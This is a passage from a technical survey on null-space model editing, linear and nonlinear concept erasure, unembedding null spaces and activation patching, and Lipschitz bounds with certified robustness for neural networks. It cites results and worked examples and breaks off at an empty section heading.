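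They therefore compared three scores with the projector on and off. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model ranks the new answer above the old one. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases, and specificity is the share of related facts that survive. Each score was nearly the same with the projector on or off over most of the range of λ.

Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 0.0001, they had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upward they stayed bounded. This pattern fits the limit of |r|/(2√λ) on a single update. Performance varied little between 0.001 and 1, with the average of the three scores changing by less than 1 point on Llama-3-8B and by about 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

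The projector may still have a small effect. At λ = 0.001 on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's specificity was 74.95 percent. A variant with the plain penalty, which seems to differ only in lacking the projector, scored 72.22 percent with almost identical efficacy. AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points between repeated runs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Fang and colleagues reported that adding the projection to three other editors raised their editing scores by 28 percent on average. Those editors restrain their updates in other ways, so both results could be right.

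A lower cutoff would make the constraint closer to exact, but Yang and colleagues found that lowering it sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, even as specificity rose. The one-fact formula suggests that this happens because removing more directions shrinks s, the usable part of the new key, so the edit makes less of the desired change. In the limit, the constraint is exact and no edit is possible.

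FisherEdit, their own method, drops the projector and penalizes changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, it averaged slightly higher than AlphaEdit:

| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit | Best of 11 other editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.73 | 88.83 | 54.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.84 | 79.21 | 60.83 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 82.69 | 84.08 | 74.05 |

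AlphaEdit is therefore still a strong editor, but these experiments undermine the explanation that it works because its edits lie in a null space.

### Beyond a few thousand edits

The original tests of AlphaEdit stopped at 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also tested AlphaEdit at that scale. The table shows AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact, in percent.

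| Study | Model | Facts per update | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100 | 98.9 | – | – |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama-3-8B | 100 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100 | – | – | 66.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | GPT-J | 100 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J | 1 | – | 95.9 | 82.6 |

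Some of the disagreement arises because the studies score edits differently. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable of all possible outputs, so a broken model scores zero. In the other studies, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, so a broken model can score around 50 percent by chance. Scores of 0 and 49 percent on Llama-3-8B may therefore reflect the same collapse.

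The recovery between 5,000 and 10,000 edits is harder to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan do not settle whether GPT-J's recovery is real. All four of their models scored between 48 and 50 percent at 5,000 edits, but under the stricter scoring GPT-J scored 95.9 percent there. A measurement error at 5,000 edits is therefore plausible, at least for GPT-J.

Leakage doesn't predict a simple ranking of the editors either. Liu and colleagues found that after 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT still succeeded on 87.1 percent while AlphaEdit had collapsed. But AlphaEdit scored 82.6 percent to MEMIT's 27.2 after 10,000 edits on GPT-J. BetaEdit did better than both in each case, and at 10,000 edits it scored 73.2 percent on Llama-3-8B and 86.0 percent on GPT-J.

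Heavy editing also damaged abilities that the edits did not target. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Fang and colleagues had suggested that null-space projection could improve a model's safety without harming its other abilities, but they did not test this.

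The method also failed on two newer models after only 2,000 edits, with an efficacy of 48.9 percent on Phi-3 and 45.3 percent on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the intended change. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text despite good efficacy scores. They traced part of the problem to the text-generation code, but correcting it did not make the models coherent.

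AlphaEdit is also weak at preserving facts from earlier edits, because it computes its projector once, before any editing, and protects facts added later only through a penalty. Lyu and colleagues inserted 100 facts one at a time and tested them again after 2,000 total edits. Accuracy on those facts had dropped by 53 percent. Their alternative, EvoEdit, removes the directions used by each edit from the projector before making the next one, which reduced the drop to 2 percent. EvoEdit also reached 98.3 percent efficacy after 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B.

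They also prove a bound on the damage from using an approximate projector. A protected key's output changes by at most the size of the update, times the length of the key, times the spectral norm of the difference between the approximate and ideal projectors. This norm never exceeds 1. When it equals 1, the bound is trivial, because it allows as much change as any update of that size could cause.

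The bound covers the directions that edits add and takes the starting projector for K₀ as given. This kind of bound would be vacuous for the model's original knowledge, K₀, because K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank. The ideal projector would therefore be zero, and its gap to any nonzero projector would be exactly 1.

### Facts outside the list

Even an exact constraint would not protect unlisted facts. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, specificity, which is measured on related facts, fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 83.1 to 75.5 percent on GPT-J. Specificity barely changed on ZsRE, a question-answering set whose unrelated questions are less similar to the edits. The CounterFact results don't show how much of the drop came from leakage and how much from keys outside the span of K₀.

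Translation shows more clearly how far apart the keys for one fact can be. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) used AlphaEdit to insert facts into Llama-3.1-8B in English, then asked about them in other languages. Efficacy was 97 percent in English and 90 percent in German, but only 59 percent in Hindi, 58 percent in Chinese and 54 percent in Urdu.

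This is partly because the same fact has a different key in each language. Verma and colleagues measured how strongly an update built from English keys acts on the corresponding keys in another language, on a scale where 1 means as strongly as in English. The figure peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. These differences are a problem for protecting facts as well as for editing them. If K₀ came only from English text, an update could leave every listed English answer intact and still change the answers to the same questions in Hindi.

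## Erasing a concept from activations, and directions that seem unused

Null-space edits limit changes to a model's weights, and concept erasure applies similar algebra to its activations. For example, a company that doesn't want a hiring model to use gender can multiply the activations by a matrix that maps the directions revealing gender to zero. Researchers also erase concepts to test whether a model relies on them, by checking how much its outputs change. A proof about erasure rules out certain ways of recovering the concept, so how informative it is depends on whether the rest of the network could recover the concept another way.

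### What linear erasure guarantees

An early method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations onto that classifier's null space, and repeats until new classifiers fail. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced this loop with a formula and proved exactly when linear erasure succeeds.

Their target is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of a concept Z from the activations X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, are both convex. By the theorem, X linearly guards Z exactly when every entry of X has zero covariance with Z.

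For an entry Xᵢ and a class j of the concept,

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

so zero covariance means that every class has the same average activation. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class's average activation. If all the classes share that average, the predictor can't do better than a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, the best constant prediction does not minimize cross-entropy among linear predictors, so some linear predictor beats it.

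Now let Σ be the matrix of covariances between activations and concept. A map of the form r(x) = Px + b changes these covariances to PΣ, so it guards the concept exactly when P maps every column of Σ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else too. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the choice with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

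r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W is a whitening matrix, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance. Q is the projector onto the column space of WΣ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

A small example shows what the whitening achieves. Let z and n be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be (z + n, n). Only the first coordinate has a nonzero covariance with z. Deleting it leaves (0, n), a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead outputs (n, n), a mean squared change of only 1, because it uses the second coordinate to restore the part of the first that is independent of z.

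The choice of erasure method can change what researchers conclude about a model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and it never removes more than that for 18 tags, because each word has exactly one tag and so the columns of Σ add up to zero. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged them most at layer 11, so the two methods would lead a researcher to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech.

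They also applied LEACE at every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 30B, this raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.62. This is good evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information that a linear predictor can extract. However, another method with the same guarantee raised the loss to 3.16, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone. Linear guardedness limits what remains of the concept without limiting the damage to everything else.

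### A concept that linear erasure misses

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product, c = ab. The covariance of a with c is the average of a²b. Since a² is always 1, this equals the average of b, which is zero. By the same argument, the covariance of b with c is also zero. The activation therefore already linearly guards c, and LEACE leaves it unchanged.

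A network with two hidden neurons can still read c perfectly:

c = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1.

When a and b are equal, one of the neurons outputs 2 and the other 0, so the result is 1. When they differ, both output 0 and the result is −1. The theorem holds here, but it doesn't limit what a later feed-forward block could do.

Even a linear classifier can extract some information, since the rule "guess 1 if a + b is greater than 1, and −1 otherwise" is right in three of the four equally likely cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. But linear guardedness alone doesn't keep a linear classifier's accuracy down to chance.

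### Classifiers trained on erased activations

People often erase a concept in the hope that a classifier they then train for another task will make decisions independent of it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that this works for some classifiers with two possible outputs. The theorem assumes that the concept also has two values, and that the activations guard it against linear rules that report only two levels of confidence, one on each side of a boundary. The classifier's output then can't reveal more about the concept than the guard allows.

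To prove this, suppose someone guesses a person's gender from the classifier's output, for instance by guessing "female" whenever the output is "nurse". The classifier separates its two outputs with a linear boundary, so this guess is a linear rule applied to the activations, and the guard already covers every such rule.

A second result in the paper quantifies the protection. Suppose half the people are women, and no linear rule identifies gender with more than 51 percent accuracy. Then the shares of men and women who receive a given output differ by at most 2 percentage points. This guarantee is informative for someone worried about a yes-or-no decision, but its premise is stronger than zero covariance. In the example above, LEACE would have nothing to erase, yet the output of a classifier that says "yes" only when a + b is greater than 1 is enough to guess c correctly three times in four.

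With more than two outputs, the protection can fail completely. For example, a linear classifier with four labels might have the scores a + b, −a + b, −a − b and a − b. The top-scoring label reveals the signs of both a and b, and therefore the product of those signs. This is possible because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Earlier researchers had argued that a language model's final layer can't recover an erased concept because it is linear. This example undermines that argument, since the model then turns its logits into probabilities over thousands of tokens.

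Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's activations for short online biographies, after erasing gender with an adversarially trained projection. Two-label classifiers trained deliberately to leak gender recovered only a little of it, and ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions leaked even less. Deliberately leaky classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all of it. These results show how much gender a classifier could leak, but one trained for an ordinary purpose may leak much less.

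Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on an ordinary task, predicting which of 28 professions a biography describes. They measured how much the classifier's ability to recognize a person's profession differed between men and women. After LEACE, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. The activations were guarded in both cases, so guardedness alone can't explain why the gap was smaller before refitting.

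### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Statistical independence would be a much stronger guarantee. If the activations are independent of a concept, anything later layers compute from those activations alone is also independent of it. Independence is hard to achieve without destroying information the model needs.

One approach uses kernels, which are similarity functions that equal the dot product of two vectors after mapping each to a longer list of features. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, these features include the product ab, so erasing the concept linearly from the features could remove what LEACE missed. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* on word vectors from which classifiers could originally predict gender with over 99 percent accuracy. When the attacker used the same kernel with the same settings, average accuracy fell to between 49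 and 75 percent, depending on the kernel.

This protection did not transfer to other nonlinear attackers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, an attacker using the same kernel scored 59 percent, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98 percent. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97 percent whichever kernel the researchers had used for erasure. Each kernel gives a different set of features, and removing gender from one set can leave it readable in another.

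Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured how much of a concept linear methods leave behind. They tuned several erasure methods until linear classifiers could recover little of the concept, then tried to recover it with small neural networks. The table gives these networks' success on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. KRaM and Obliviator are designed for nonlinear erasure.

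| Erasure method | Gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses | Background in bird photographs | Dialect in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89 | 79.83 | 55.99 |
| LEACE | 98.05 | 74.60 | 55.14 |
| Obliviator | 93.38 | 68.36 | 50.00 |
| KRaM | 76.64 | 40.71 | 36.37 |

Attackers recovered the least information about the erased concept from KRaM in all three cases, but KRaM also lowered accuracy on the main task more than LEACE or Obliviator did.

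A score of 98.05 corresponds to about 99 percent accuracy when both genders count equally, so LEACE gave almost no protection against this kind of attacker. An attacker who knew each person's profession could also do well with linear classifiers. Separate ones for surgeons and nurses scored 95.09 after LEACE, because men and women can have the same average activations overall but different averages within each profession.

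Obliviator's high scores seem to conflict with the paper that introduced it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that the method brought nonlinear attackers close to chance on three datasets, where the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The way Pont and Garth chose settings may explain the difference. They required only low linear leakage and then chose the settings that best preserved the main task, which favors light erasure.

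Obliviator minimizes a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent. A value of zero would guarantee that no attacker could recover the concept from the activations, but training on a finite sample only brings an estimate of the measure close to zero. The evidence for protection is therefore that particular attackers failed, which doesn't guarantee that others would fail too.

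Strong erasure can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learned a projection that makes the distributions of activations for men and women as similar as possible. Keeping 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions cut a nonlinear attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4 to 54.1 percent, close to the 53.5 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0 to 54.1 percent. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9 percent on gender and 65.5 percent on profession.

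The damage from full erasure depends partly on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that full erasure from DeepSeek's activations only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting profession when the method had access to the profession labels. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can protect against all nonlinear attackers without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

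### Directions the unembedding does not read

Some null-space arguments concern information that remains in the activations but seems to have no effect. If the unembedding matrix U maps a vector v to zero, then U(x + v) = Ux, so adding v to U's input can't change the logits. This doesn't by itself show that a component that writes v to the residual stream just before the end has no effect on the output.

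The conclusion fails because transformers normalize the residual stream before applying U. RMS normalization, a common choice, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and U reads only the first coordinate. Normalization divides by √(9/2), or about 2.12, so the first coordinate becomes 1.41. If a component then adds 4 to the second coordinate, the stream becomes (3, 4) and the divisor rises to about 3.54. The first coordinate is now 0.85 after normalization, 40 percent lower than before, even though the component changed only the coordinate that U doesn't read.

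If two tokens have logits equal to plus and minus this coordinate, the probability of the first falls from 94 to 85 percent. It still ranks first, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. So a weaker guarantee still holds for RMS normalization without biases. A final component that writes only to unread directions can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks first.

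Trained models use this mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. The unembedding barely reads about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and these neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. Training normally penalizes large weights, so the neurons' large weights suggest that they do something useful.

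The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the normalization's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

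One of the neurons seems to hedge against confident mistakes. GPT-2 Small assigns very high probability to the next token when a passage repeats. Fixing this neuron's activation at its average from the passage's first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by up to 70 percent. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at the unembedding's null space would have dismissed this neuron.

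### Patching a direction the network ignores

Unread directions can also mislead researchers who swap parts of activations between prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a swap along one direction can change the output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the feature.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 2 for one prompt and −2 for another, but later layers ignore it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Replacing either prompt's activation, (2, 0) or (−2, 0), with the other's does not change the output.

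We now copy only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two directions. The two activations have components √2 and −√2 along v, so the swap adds 2√2 × v = (2, 2) to the second activation, which becomes (0, 2). The dormant number moves from 0 to 2 and the answer changes, although neither prompt would have moved that number. The false claim that gender controls the verb, described earlier, gets its support in a similar way.

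In Llama-3-8B, the second matrix of each feed-forward block maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so its null space has at least 10,240 dimensions. When gradient descent searches for a direction that changes the output, it can find one that combines a null-space direction with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues also show that swaps along a single direction correspond approximately to simple weight edits, so an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact being edited.

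They found such a direction in a task where a language model must work out which of two people receives an object. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites their finding that patching the direction reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole feed-forward layer scored −8 percent on the same measure. It also points out that patching the direction never changes the activation more than patching the whole layer would, so checking for unusually large changes won't expose the problem.

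According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. One can't tell from the algebra alone whether they are right. In the example, the second number equals the sum of the components along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, divided by √2, so one could say that the network reads both components and that they cancel on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible as a general account, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain a pair of components that cancel perfectly.

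The swap shows that the direction can steer the model, which may be all an engineer needs. Showing that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs takes more evidence. Makelov and colleagues provide some for a different direction in the same task, and they checked that direction against earlier findings about the model's mechanism. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion. Comparing a partial swap with a full one is a useful but not decisive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

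## Lipschitz bounds on trained networks

A Lipschitz bound K limits the effect of a change in any direction, whereas null-space arguments identify directions in which a change has no effect. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has some finite K, so the existence of a bound constrains nothing. A bound is informative when K is small compared with the network's margins, which rarely happens unless engineers train for it.

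### Computing a global bound

For layers applied in sequence, the product bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. The same product appears in bounds on a network's error on new data. Residual connections need a different rule because each block adds its output to its input. If two inputs differ by d, the block's outputs differ by at most Kd, where K is the block's Lipschitz constant, so the sums differ by at most (1 + K)d. A 1-Lipschitz block can therefore double the bound, and 24 such blocks in a row multiply it by 2^24, or about 17 million.

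*LipsFormer* (2023), a redesign of the transformer, reduces this growth by multiplying each block's output by a small number α before adding it to the block's input. Each factor is then 1 + αK. With n blocks and α = 1/n, the product is at most e^K, however many blocks there are. For 1-Lipschitz blocks, this lowers the bound from 17 million to about 2.72.

The usual dot-product attention is a more serious obstacle because it has no finite Lipschitz bound, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. Its attention scores are products of the tokens' vectors, so when the vectors are large, small changes in them change the scores a lot.

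Suppose each token holds a single number, and the score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. The last of three tokens holds 0, and the other two hold 10 and −10. All the last token's scores are 0, so it averages the three numbers equally and outputs 0. If the last token changes to 0.1, its scores with the others become 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8. If the others hold 100 and −100 instead, changing the last token from 0 to 0.01 produces the same two scores and an output of 57.5, so the output moves 5,750 times as far as the input. Larger numbers would raise this ratio without limit.

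Attention has a finite Lipschitz bound over vectors of limited size. Layer normalization limits their size, but Brau and colleagues note that its amplification of small input changes grows without limit as the entries of a vector become nearly equal. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which makes layer normalization's bound finite but still very large.

### Tighter bounds than the product

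Since computing the exact constant is NP-hard, researchers look for tighter upper bounds. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses known properties of the activation functions. For example, if the input to a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies one such inequality for each neuron by a nonnegative number, adds the results, and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable K. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve, though slowly when the network is large.

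LipSDP improves on the product bound for some of the two-neuron networks from the start of this report. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, LipSDP gives a bound of 1, while the product bound is 2. The rescaling that raised the product bound to 100.01 leaves LipSDP's at 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, both methods give 2, twice the true constant. LipSDP gives 2 because it allows both neurons to be fully on at once, although at most one is on for any x.

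Kuang and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds on a three-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP, lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling the neurons to minimize the product bound gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, so more than half of ECLipsE's improvement came from undoing bad scaling. They also proved that, for some networks, changing only the biases can make the true Lipschitz constant range from 0 to about the product bound. LipSDP ignores biases, so it gives the same bound whatever the biases are.

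Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into shorter pieces and multiplying their bounds. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound.

The version of LipSDP that Fazlyab and colleagues called the most accurate, which adds inequalities for pairs of neurons, turned out to be unsound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gave a counterexample in which this version incorrectly certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function shaped like a cosine. The versions with separate multipliers for each neuron or layer remain valid.

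Fazlyab and colleagues judged the tightness of their bounds by comparing them with the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. But for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), this norm is 2, while the true constant is 1, so a bound close to it is not necessarily tight.

A bound can also be made tighter by restricting it to a ball around one input, which makes it a local bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) goes through the layers in order, calculates the range of values each neuron can take over the ball, and uses it to narrow the possible slopes of the neuron's activation function. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on inputs from 1 to 3, both neurons are always on, so both slopes are exactly 1 and the bound is exactly 0. As the ball grows, fewer neurons have a fixed slope and the advantage over a global bound disappears.

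### From a bound to a certified radius

Suppose a network's top-scoring class is A, its margin is m, and its logits are K-Lipschitz. For another class B to overtake A, the difference between their logits has to change by at least m. That difference is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 elsewhere. The vector has length √2, so moving the logits by a distance s changes the difference by at most √2 s. An input change of size d therefore changes the difference by at most √2Kd and can't alter the top class as long as

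d < m/(√2K).

The right-hand side is called the certified radius. The example in the first section had no √2 because K there was the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. Once K is known, finding the radius for an input takes only one run of the network. The certificate shows that the classifier's answer stays the same within this radius, even if that answer is wrong.

The value of K, even when it is 1, rules out nothing about a classifier's decisions until someone measures the classifier's margins. If K is 100 and the margin is 10, the radius is 0.07. Dividing every logit by 100 makes the network 1-Lipschitz but shrinks the margin to 0.1, so the radius is still 0.07. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) credits Béthune and colleagues with pointing out that any Lipschitz classifier can be rescaled this way.

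A large margin is equally uninformative without the Lipschitz constant K. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, meaning that no smaller change to the image could alter its classification.

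### Loose bounds and sensitive networks

A tiny certified radius can mean that the upper bound on K is loose or that the network is sensitive. Gradients help distinguish the two. The Jacobian is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the input, and its spectral norm measures how far a very small input change can move the logits, relative to the size of the change. The norm at any input is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and the largest norm over many inputs is a better lower bound.

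*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs. The largest slope at the training points, which is a lower bound, was 135.8, and the product bound, which is an upper bound, was 389.1. The input space was small enough to sample a million points across it, and the largest slope among them was 144.2. The lower bound was therefore much closer than the product bound to the network's actual sensitivity.

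For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product bound was already around 10^27 before training. With the smaller ResNet18, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes to look for sensitive inputs that the data might have missed. The slopes at these blends were less than twice as steep as those at the original images. This suggests that nearly all of the gap is looseness in the product bound, although sampling can't rule out a rare input with a much steeper slope.

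Computing K exactly still wouldn't give most ordinary classifiers a useful guarantee. ResNet-56 lost a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so its true constant is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. No sound method could certify a radius above 0.07 for that photograph, because an image at that distance changes the answer. Ordinary networks tend to have both loose estimates of K and real sensitivity to small changes, and only training can fix the sensitivity.

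### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound on transformers throughout training. They used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a small, known spectral norm, so each step can increase a weight matrix's spectral norm only by a limited amount. After every step, they brought the matrix's singular values, which are its stretch factors along perpendicular directions, back under a chosen cap. In some runs they reduced only the singular values above the cap, and in others they scaled down the whole matrix.

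They also changed the architecture. Each of the N residual connections outputs (N − 1)/N times its input plus 1/N times its block's output, so it is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. They divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the vectors instead of the usual √d and rescaled attention by a constant, which together make it 1-Lipschitz for vectors of limited size. They removed layer normalization and capped the size of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

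The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, while the loss depends on how much probability it gave each correct token.

| Model | Cap on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
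| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 was far less accurate than the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text.

Loss is a fairer measure than accuracy here. Dividing the last model's logits by 10^263 would, in theory, give a 10-Lipschitz transformer that is still 39.5 percent accurate, because division doesn't change which token ranks first. But it would make the probabilities almost equal across a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and raise the loss to about 10.8. The constrained model with a bound of 10 reached a loss of 5.047, so its low bound doesn't come from scaling alone.

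For a margin of 5 and a Lipschitz bound of 10, the formula gives a certified radius of 5/(10√2), or about 0.35. With a bound of 10^264, the radius is about 3.5 × 10^−264, which is too small to cover a rounding error.

These figures treat K as a bound on ordinary distances, but Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and take the largest value over all token positions. An RMS change of 1 across 50,000 logits could come from a single logit moving by √50,000, or about 224. The two radii are therefore about 224 times smaller in their norm, at 0.0016 and 1.6 × 10^−266.

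Even the better radius is unlikely to cover any change to the text. The embeddings have an RMS of 1, so replacing a token with an unrelated one, whose embedding is perpendicular, moves the input by about 1.4. A certificate of 0.0016 guarantees robustness to slight noise in the embeddings, but not to a different word. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that avoids this problem by measuring distance as the number of edits to the text.

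The feed-forward blocks account for only about 12 of the bound's exponent of 264. With a cap of 16, each feed-forward block has a bound of 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227, where the divisor comes from the rescaled activation function. The model has 24 residual connections, so each feed-forward block multiplies the running bound by 23/24 + 227/24, or about 10.4. Together, the twelve blocks multiply it by about 10^12.

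Nearly all the rest must come from the 12 attention blocks. An attention block's bound grows with the product of the sizes of the vectors it handles, and a proof has to allow for the largest sizes the weights permit. The feed-forward blocks alone could enlarge the activations by a factor of more than 10^12. But the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the proof covers activations far larger than any that occurred. The bound is probably very loose, though small activations don't prove that the model is insensitive to changes in its input. Gradients at real inputs would be better evidence of that.

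Smaller models did better. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger, unconstrained reference model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the reference model may not have been carefully tuned.

They also compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers that were both about 45 percent accurate. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When they searched for small changes to the images that would fool the classifiers, the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as they allowed larger changes. However, they tested only particular attacks, and the 500-fold difference in the bounds doesn't mean that one classifier is 500 times as robust.

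### Image classifiers trained for certificates

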